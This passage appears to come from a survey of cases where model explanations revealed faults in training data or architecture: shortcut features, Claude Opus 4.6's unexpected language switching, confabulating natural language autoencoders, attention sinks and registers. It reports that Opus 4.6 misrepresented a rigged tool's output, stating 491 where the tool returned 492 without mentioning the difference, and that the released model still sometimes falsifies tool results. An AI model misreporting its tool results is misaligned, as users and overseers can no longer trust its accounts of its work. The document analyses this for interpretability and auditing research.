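Rules also exposed a fault in a system that learned from data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

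The doctors on the project could explain this. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was therefore real, but a model that used it to decide who needed a hospital bed would have sent home patients with asthma, whose survival depended on hospital care.

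The explanation of this model led the researchers to reject the neural networks, which they assumed had learned the same pattern from the same records. They could have dealt with the asthma pattern, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, and they had no good way of finding those in a neural network. They chose logistic regression instead, which was less accurate but had weights they could read.

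Caruana and colleagues later trained an explainable-by-design model on the pneumonia data. It computes risk as a sum of separate curves, one for each feature and some for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers proposed that experts delete or redraw such curves. Editing the curves after training avoids a problem in the wolf example, where retraining without the snow input made the classifier rely more on the sky.

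This repair is hard to test on the original records. The patients with asthma in those records had received the intensive care, so a model that rates them as high-risk will probably score slightly worse than one that rates them as low-risk. The justification for the repair is the doctors' knowledge of how the hospitals treated patients.

### A tag on horse photographs

A person can read a list of rules, but explaining a photograph classifier may take thousands of heatmaps, one for each picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to sort them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) The method computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones, so a person only has to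 look at a few examples from each group.

For a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group of horse pictures. In another group, they highlighted a small line of text near the bottom edge. The text was a source tag from a photo archive, and it appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of test with altered inputs. The test shows what the existing classifier relied on, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not retrain that classifier on pictures without tags. They did examine a deep network for the same task,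 which had first been trained on a much larger collection of pictures, and it did not depend on the tag. How much harm the same flawed photographs do can therefore depend on other design choices.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Finding and removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2022), introduced a repair method called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which has two versions. The first adds the artefact, such as a tag, to pictures of other classes and then fine-tunes the network, so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. The network may then learn the intended feature or another shortcut. The second version, which needs no training, finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the artefact and inserts a layer that permanently removes it, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Both versions reduced the networks' reliance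 on artefacts in tests that included a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

### COVID-19 and the edges of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. These networks performed excellently on held-back scans from the sources used in training, but much worse on scans from other hospitals.

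The explanations helped to identify the cause of that drop. Heatmaps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place on a scan to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a second network to make COVID-positive scans look negative and negative scans look positive, and it altered some of the same features. When they swapped the letters between scans, the classifier's output shifted.

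DeGrave and colleagues traced the fault to the training data, in which scans of COVID-19 patients came from one source and scans of other people from another. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the label. The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals had the same fault, but in the COVID-19 data the builders had created the correlation by merging collections. The obvious remedy is to collect both kinds of scan from the same hospitals. The researchers had built their networks to study published methods, so the diagnosis did not lead to a corrected product.

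They also argue that testing at other hospitals is not enough, because a shortcut may work there too. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a network that recognises the position will do well at all of them without detecting the disease. Heatmaps can reveal such a shortcut even when no test score drops.

### Claude Opus 4.6 answers in Russian

Anthropic used explanations in a similar way shortly before it released its commercial language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. During training, early versions sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release, gives the example of a person in despair who writes at three in the morning that their mother is asleep in the next room and that they are drinking vodka. An early version replied in Russian.

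The vodka is an obvious possible cause. To investigate, Anthropic's staff used a tool that turns a model's activations into English text, which the system card calls an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later described the method in full in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, under the name natural language autoencoder.

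### How a natural language autoencoder works

People must label the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. A natural language autoencoder instead translates an activation into a few short paragraphs. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor.

The process starts with an activation h from one layer of the original model, recorded after the model has read one token. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with h inserted where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. It then writes a description, z. The reconstructor sees only this description. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, with an extra step that turns its own activation at the end of the text into a guess, ĥ,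 at the original. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

If the description leaves out something important about h, the reconstruction is less accurate and the loss goes up. Training changes both copies to lower the loss. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it generates descriptions and becomes more likely to write the kind that lead to a good reconstruction. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from how it wrote before this training.

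Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. They divide the loss by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, then subtract that ratio from 1. Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. With a loss of 0.15 and an average squared distance of 0.5, the score is 0.7.

Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a token, so the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and describe what a language model would represent internally at the end of each one. They fine-tuned the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these descriptions, which typically brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the reconstruction loss then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

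### Confabulated explanations

The loss rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, whether or not they are true. Many contain confabulations, invented details that anyone can disprove by looking at the input. For a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted a nonexistent line about wearing a white jacket.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports rates of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes. However, the researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text. Nobody can look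 up what a model was thinking, so claims about that may be more or less reliable than claims about the text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the method itself, because a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this with an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another on starting descriptions that they had asked Claude to make false.

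| Starting descriptions | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | Variance explained after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two had almost the same reconstruction score, although more than 99% of the second one's claims were false. One reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which was about the last word, still scored 0.67. The experiment used a small model and a small training set, and even its ordinary autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the numbers do not apply to Opus 4.6. But they show that a good reconstruction score is no evidence that the descriptions are true.

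Some evidence also supports the method. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the meaning of the text rather than in a hidden code. They also edited a description of Opus 4.6's activations partway through the carrot couplet, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, and added the resulting change to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time.

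### From the explanations to the training data

For the message about vodka, the description at the word "next" included the claim that "the text opens with Russian", which is false because the message opens in English. The description at "sitting" was of broken English, probably translated from Russian. Both words come before "vodka". The recurring theme of a Russian speaker was useful, but anyone who rejected every description containing a false statement would have discarded the one at "next".

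Anthropic's staff checked the theme with a sparse autoencoder, in which a direction representing Russia also activated at "next". This is better evidence than another description from the same verbaliser, because a sparse autoencoder works differently and does not start from another model's guesses. The researchers also replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian. This agrees with the descriptions, which had suggested that the vodka was not necessary for the switch. The test changed only one word in one message, so it does not show which other cues the model used.

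They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, starting long before the model began writing it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser was not bringing up foreign languages at random.

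The researchers then asked why a model would learn to guess a user's native language from faint clues in English text. They suspected that in some fine-tuning examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but forgotten to translate the response. To predict a Russian response to an English prompt, for example, the model has to infer that the prompt was originally in Russian, and slightly unnatural phrasing is one of the few clues available. After enough such examples, it might treat an ordinary English message with similar phrasing the same way. When staff searched the training data, they found examples like this.

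Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the discovery "corroborated" their hypothesis. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, says that the researchers discovered training data that "caused" the behaviour. The published evidence supports the more cautious wording, because it shows that the faulty examples existed and provide a plausible mechanism, but not that they were the cause. To show that, Anthropic would have to train the model from the same starting point with and without the examples, and compare how often each version switched languages. Anthropic has not reported such a comparison, or said how many faulty examples there were or whether anyone removed or corrected them. The system card attributes the behaviour to earlier versions of the model, but many things change between versions, so this does not show that the examples were the cause.

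An accurate description of activations also may not allow a builder to predict the effect of a change. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a study that tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders gave no advantage over reading the transcript. Using Qwen3-8B, another small model, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and found that performance stopped improving early in training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Predicting the effect of different training data is presumably harder.

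Bazzani and Mossing reduced confabulations by having another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones for a short period at the end of training. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and hedged.

### A wrong answer key and a misreported tool result

The same audit traced another oddity to training. In its reasoning on a geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24, wrote 48 instead, noticed the mistake and made it again. The answer key used in training was wrong, and it had rewarded the model more for answering 48. Anthropic's researchers already suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers before they used explanations. A natural language autoencoder then produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" at a token in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything.

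Anthropic also used an attribution graph, a diagram showing which internal features (the directions of a sparse autoencoder) are estimated to have contributed to an output, and through which other features. In the graph, the answer traced back to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. The explanations supported an existing hypothesis. The wrong answer key is more direct confirmation than in the Russian case, because it belonged to the same problem that the model got wrong. Anthropic does not describe a retraining test for this case either. It reports that it did not see such distress in ordinary pilot use.

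In another case, the explanations led to a diagnosis but did not reveal a fault in the data. Anthropic had found through automated tests that Opus 4.6 sometimes misrepresented the output of its tools. In one test, the model had to run a short program whose correct result was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the discrepancy.

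The attribution graph suggested that the model wrote 491 because it had already worked out that answer while reading the question. When it wrote the answer, a feature for numbers ending in 91, from its own calculation, competed with a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool, and the first was stronger. Some features related to deception were active, but only after the model had written 491. The natural language autoencoder's output also referred to a deceptive or subtly wrong answer only from that point. Anthropic concluded that the model had not planned to deceive anyone, but had registered afterwards that its report was misleading.

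A developer would need to fix a model that plans to deceive its users differently from one that relies too much on its own arithmetic. For the second problem, the developer might add training examples in which a tool's result differs from the model's own calculation and the correct response is to report the disagreement. This remedy is a guess, because the graph does not show which examples led the model to prefer its own answer. Anthropic reports no training change based on the diagnosis. According to the system card, the released Opus 4.6 still sometimes falsifies the results of tools that fail or return something unexpected.

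### Missing failures and missing comparisons

These cases show that explanations can lead builders to real faults. They do not show how often this happens, because people rarely publish cases in which they read explanations and found nothing. The published cases do not include a count of any other suggestions from the autoencoder that Anthropic's staff followed up and found to be wrong. The problem is worse for a method that produces several claims at every token, many of them false, because someone who already knows the cause of a fault can easily find a claim that seems to have pointed to it.

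The computation required also limits what staff can find through explanations. A natural language autoencoder writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so staff have to know roughly where to look. In the Russian case, they had noticed the strange replies before anyone examined an activation.

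The reports also rarely compare explanations with reading the data directly. Someone looking through the horse photographs might well have noticed that a fifth of them carried the same tag. A careful reader of the COVID-19 datasets' documentation could have seen that the positive and negative scans came from different places. A builder whose model answers English prompts in Russian could write a simple filter for training examples in which the prompt and response are in different languages. The filter would also catch legitimate examples, such as requests for translations, but someone could sort through those. The descriptions of activations may have made this search more precise or suggested it sooner, but measuring how much time they saved would have required a second team working from the behaviour alone.

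A benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built around a deliberately misaligned model allows such a comparison. AI agents with a tool for searching the right part of the training data did well without the autoencoder. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to search fine-tuning data directly, before a puzzling answer prompts them to look.

Reading the data also has limits. A table of death rates would have shown that pneumonia patients with asthma did unusually well, but someone would have had to think of making that table out of hundreds of possible ones. An explanation narrows the search to patterns the model has learned. In MYCIN's case, reading the rules would not have been enough, because the expert considered every rule he saw correct and the fault was a missing rule. Davis notes that there is no easy way to tell from the contents of a knowledge base what it lacks. The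 expert found the gap only when the program was wrong about a patient and he could follow its reasoning to the point where it had no rule to apply.

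## Case reports of architectures changed after looking inside a network

Looking inside a trained network can also reveal a fault in its architecture, which better training data may not fix. Builders also improve architectures by trial and error, so they might have found the change in each of these cases without the explanation. They mostly wanted better performance, whereas the builders of weight-sparse transformers force most of a network's weights to zero so that people can trace its circuits.

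### AlexNet's first two layers

AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Its first layer applied 11-by-11-pixel filters to each photograph and moved them 4 pixels at a time, a distance known as the stride. Little theory guided the choice of such numbers. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes the field before 2013 as relying mainly on "hit-and-trial".

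In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) looked for a better basis for choosing an architecture. First-layer filters work directly on pixels, so they can be viewed as small pictures. For deeper layers, they picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small region, they put that value back in its original position. They then removed negative values, applied the layer's filters in reverse, and repeated these steps down to the pixels. This produced a picture of the pattern that caused the activation.

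Visualizations of AlexNet's first two layers showed two problems. Most first-layer filters responded either to very fine detail or to broad, smooth areas, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too sparsely. If a network samples only every fourth pixel, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels seem to repeat every 20. Sampling every second pixel preserves the true spacing.

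Zeiler and Fergus reduced the stride from 4 to 2 and the filter size from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures. On the ImageNet validation photographs, the top-5 error (the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5% in the modified network. The share of wrong first guesses fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

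This comparison does not isolate the effect of the two changes. The new network also had full connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, where AlexNet's designers had left some out to split the network across two graphics cards. Halving the stride makes the first layer apply each filter at about four times as many positions, and the extra computation may have helped regardless of aliasing.

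Trial and error could have found the same change, because filter size and stride are two small whole numbers. Zeiler and Fergus found by varying layer sizes that enlarging the middle layers lowered the error further, to 16.0%. But one training run took about 12 days on a single graphics card. At that speed, trying five filter sizes with three strides would have taken 180 days, so a picture that pointed to the stride was valuable.

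The argument about aliasing is stronger than the one about missing frequencies, since sampling theory connects aliasing directly to the stride. It is less obvious why smaller filters should fill a gap in the middle frequencies. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes subjectivity as a major limitation of such visualizations, which usually only the method's inventors have inspected.

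### Spots in the attention maps of vision transformers

The new filter size and stride did not become a general rule. Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, usually start by cutting an image into separate square patches 14 or 16 pixels wide and turning each patch into a token. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through attention, which computes how much weight each token gives to each of the others. An extra class token, not tied to any patch, collects information about the whole image. A heatmap of its attention weights, called an attention map, shows which patches it draws on.

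The attention maps of DINO, a vision transformer from Meta, followed the outlines of objects so well that a program called LOST could use the network to find objects without labels. Its successor, DINOv2, did better on other tasks but worked poorly with LOST. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) looked at DINOv2's attention maps and found bright spots in empty parts of the background.

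The spots came from about 2% of the patch tokens, whose activations were roughly ten times as large as normal. In a 40-layer DINOv2 model, these outliers emerged around layer 15, and only after a third of training was complete. Only the largest three of six model sizes had them. They mostly appeared on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as a piece of plain sky.

Darcet and colleagues then trained probes on the outliers and on ordinary patch tokens. The probes correctly identified a patch's position in the image from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. Outliers held more information about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, a classifier given a single outlier identified the type of aircraft correctly 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one given a single ordinary token. The researchers proposed that large networks learn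 to recognise redundant patches, discard the information in their tokens, and use those tokens to store information about the whole image.

If the network overwrites patches because it needs somewhere to store this information, it should stop once it has another place to store it. To test this, Darcet and colleagues trained new models with and without registers, which are learned tokens added to the input and ignored at the output. In the models with registers, the large activations appeared in the registers instead of the patches. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but they used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

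| Model | Objects found by LOST, without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| DeiT-III | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8% | 37.1% |

Adding registers also removed OpenCLIP's spots, but its results with LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007 got slightly worse, apparently because the features LOST used had never contained the spots. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, so a team that judged architectures by ImageNet accuracy alone could easily have dismissed registers as negligible.

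Darcet and colleagues point out that the Memory Transformer had added similar tokens in 2020 to improve translation, without any diagnosis of spots. Their explanation of the spots gave a reason to try such tokens in vision and an idea of which test would show the benefit. Poor results with LOST had already shown that something was wrong, but would not have suggested this remedy.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in one OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. They could make outliers appear in any patch by moving the activations of such neurons there. To clear the outliers from the patches without retraining, they added one untrained token, filled with zeros, and moved the activations to it. With LOST on the same photographs, DINOv2 scored 32.2% unchanged, 53.8% with the untrained token and 56.2%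 with trained registers.

This experiment is better evidence of what causes the outliers than the probes are. It also shows that the network needs them, because OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without providing another token. Trial and error is unlikely to have found this repair, since it requires knowing which few of many thousands of neurons to edit.

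Cleaner attention maps are not always more accurate. Jiang and colleagues also used the maps to separate objects from their background. DINOv2 scored 38.3 without registers, 33.9 with trained registers and 38.9 with the untrained token on a common measure, the overlap between the predicted and true areas. The version with trained registers scored highest on another measure, the share of correctly labelled pixels.

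In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that registers clean DINOv2's maps and slightly raise its accuracy on ImageNet. They also found outliers in several small models, and attention spots without unusually large activations in one version of DINOv2. Outliers stored different information in two other kinds of vision transformer, which process images at several scales. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the underlying cause still unknown.

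Registers remain in use. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that outliers returned when Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding four registers removed them, while an alternative that modified the attention calculation left some behind.

### Why language models attend to the first token

Language models have similar outliers, usually at the first token of a text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues came across them while trying to save memory (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A language model stores data about every token it has read, so one way to save memory in a long conversation is to keep only the data for the most recent tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token; a value of 5 corresponds to guessing among five equally likely tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, but 5.40 when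 it kept the latest 1,020 plus the book's first four.

The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, the perplexity was still only 5.60. In most layers, the model gave a large share of its attention to the tokens at the start of the text, whatever they were. The researchers named such tokens attention sinks.

Their explanation starts from the formula for attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run the calculation separately. For the current token, a head computes a score sᵢ for every token i that it can see, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

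aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Each token also has a value, which is a list of numbers. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its token's weight. The weights always add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a low weight, even when none of them is relevant.

If an attention head gives three irrelevant tokens a score of −5 each, each token still gets a weight of one third, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The head then adds an average of their irrelevant values to the calculation. If the first token's score is 0 instead, it gets 98.7% of the weight and the others get 0.7% each. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value is unusually small, so a head that gives it nearly all the weight outputs almost nothing. This is useful when the head has no useful information to add. The first token suits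 this role because every later token can attend to it.

If this explanation is right, sinks should disappear when the weights no longer have to add up to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested this by training models with an unnormalised sigmoid in place of the softmax. The measured rate of sinks fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the models predicted text about as well as those with softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve an artificial task in which the model must respond only to a trigger, while another kind of attention can solve it without one. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing one set of learned constants almost eliminated GPT-2's sink, but concluded that no single mechanism accounts for sinks in all models.

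### Learned sink terms and gates

Xiao and colleagues used the simplest response, keeping the first few tokens, which requires no retraining. They also trained small models with an extra learned token at the start of every text. Such a model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only that token and the recent ones, compared with 18.49 for an ordinary model with one initial token and 18.05 with two.

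Another remedy changes the formula. Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax, and *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes how OpenAI later replaced the 1 with a learned quantity, exp(b):

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

In Miller's version, where b = 0, three scores of −5 give weights of only 0.7% each, so the head can produce a near-zero output without a sink. In practice, models trained with this version still relied on the first token. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with it and then dropped the initial tokens, perplexity rose to 29,214.

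OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025 for anyone to download, learn a separate b for each head. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this lets a head ignore every token, and cites both Miller's idea and the work on attention sinks. The explanation therefore reached a widely used product, although the card reports no comparison with a model that lacks the term. The term may also replace only part of what a sink does. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the term has no value vector and suggests that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token.

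Xiaomi adopted OpenAI's learned term in a model where most layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens and a few attend to the whole text. Short windows save computation but can harm performance. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the learned term dramatically improved models with this mix of layers, so that they matched or beat models in which every layer attends to the whole text. It also calls the theory behind sinks an open research question, so Xiaomi relied more on the measured benefit than on the explanation. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes a successor that keeps the mix of layers, with windows of 128 tokens.

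A third remedy multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token's activations. A gate near 0 silences the head. The learned term b already acts as a simple gate, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves. If Z stands for Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), the modified weight equals the ordinary softmax weight times

Z / (exp(b) + Z).

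In the example with three scores of −5 and b = 0, this factor is about 0.02. It depends only on how high the scores are overall, whereas a separate gate can use anything in the token's activations.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the best place for such a gate largely by trial and error. They compared more than 30 variants, including some in models with 15 billion parameters, and afterwards analysed why some worked better. The variants described next are all from the larger models.

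| Variant | Perplexity | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values, before the weighted sum | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

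The last two rows support the view that sinks substitute for a gate, because sinks remain strong when the gate can't respond to the input or can't close. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found the same in models with 7 billion parameters. A gate that depended on the current activations cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%, while a fixed gate reduced it only to 42.2%.

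Removing the attention sink explains only part of the improvement in predictions. Gating the values produced most of the improvement in perplexity but left almost 30% of the attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues obtained about two thirds of the improvement without a gate, by rescaling each head's output to a standard size. They attribute this to the extra non-linear step, which lets the layer compute a wider range of functions. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, perplexity fell only from 10.1 to 10.0 when the sinks disappeared.

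Gates helped more with long texts. Qiu and colleagues used a standard technique to extend the length of text their models could handle from 32,000 tokens to 128,000. On a test of finding and using information in texts of 128,000 tokens, the model without a gate scored 31.65 and the gated one 58.82. Before the extension, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt badly to the extension, but they have no rigorous explanation. Gated models also tolerated faster training that made ungated ones fail.

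Explanation and trial and error both led to this change. *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues, found that some heads were learning to "do nothing" and proposed gates to make this easier. Qiu and colleagues name it as the closest earlier work. The 2023 paper aimed to remove large activations, which make it hard to store a model's numbers with less precision. Its diagnosis therefore suggested gates two years earlier, but only Qiu and colleagues' broad comparison showed where to put them and that they improve large language models in general. Alibaba, whose Qwen team led the comparison, included the gates in its Qwen3-Next models in September 2025.

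### Induction heads and recall tasks

In the last case, the explanation provided a test for new architectures. Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021 and 2022. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Take the sequence

Vera Okoro met Tom . Then Vera

and suppose that each word is one token. A model with this circuit predicts "Okoro" next, even if it has never seen the name before. The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

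1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it. At "Okoro", it adds the information "the previous token was Vera" to the activations.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Vera" searches for a position with the information "the previous token was Vera". It finds "Okoro", gives it a high weight and copies it to the prediction.

The induction head circuit shows what attention is good at, and so what an architecture without attention might lack. Designers wanted such an architecture because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Many of the alternatives process a text from left to right and compress it into a memory of fixed size. Designers tested whether these alternatives could do what an induction head does by training tiny models on artificial sequences, which takes far less computation than training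 a full language model. In a typical recall task, the model is given "A 4 B 7 C 2 B" and must output 7.

The H3 paper (2022) showed that earlier alternatives to attention failed at tasks of this kind, and H3 was designed to pass them. One component stores recent tokens, much as the first head in the circuit does, and multiplication lets the model compare tokens across the sequence. The Hyena paper (2023) used recall tasks to choose among types of long convolution. Mamba (2023) can select at each token what to store and what to forget. When trained to imitate an induction head on sequences of 256 tokens, it still succeeded on sequences of a million.

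Passing these tests did not guarantee good language modelling. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, the family that includes H3 and Hyena. The best gated convolution models were still up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than attention models on a large collection of text. *Zoology* attributes 82% of the gap to recalling information from earlier in the same text. On this kind of recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

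The earlier tasks were too easy because they usually required a model to recall only one item per sequence, while real text may require many, at unpredictable points. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder task, in which a model might read "A 4 B 7 C 2" and then have to give the numbers paired with B, A and C in turn. A model with attention can look back at every pair, but a model with a fixed-size memory must have stored them all. When some of the same researchers designed Based (2024), which combines an approximation of attention that takes less compute with exact attention over a short window, they used this task to measure how much recall a model gains from a larger memory.

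Probably no one needed the circuit to arrive at these tests. Researchers had been giving neural networks recall tasks since at least 2014, years before induction heads were described. The 82% figure came from comparing predictions on real text, which doesn't require looking inside a network. The circuit did give designers a reason to believe that such a simple task matters for language, and H3's components resemble its two steps. But a team could have discovered the weakness by examining which words its model got wrong, as Arora and colleagues did.

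None of these alternatives has replaced attention in the leading open models, but several models from 2025 combine one of them with attention. Nvidia's Nemotron-H consists mostly of Mamba-style layers and simple feed-forward layers, with a few attention layers. In Qwen3-Next, three out of every four layers use a fixed-size memory, and the fourth uses attention with the gates that Qiu and colleagues tested.

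## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

The builders in the case reports did not know in advance what was wrong with their models, so nobody could count the faults their explanations failed to reveal. Researchers can count missed faults if they plant the faults themselves. They might train a model on data with a known shortcut, give people or programs an explanation of the model, and record how many find the fault.

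In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), Davis, Glenski and colleagues recommend giving everyone the same task but withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen group. If that group does just as well with only the model's outputs, the explanation did not help.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known planted fault is the link between wolves and snow used in the worked example. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a real classifier on 20 photographs with this link. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

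"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment with a classifier deliberately trained on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished the animals, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

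No group of students looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Both errors already suggested that the classifier was relying on snow, which is probably how 12 students noticed this without explanations. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to have raised that number to 25. The experiment also didn't include a classifier without a planted fault, so it can't show whether LIME would have made students distrust that too.

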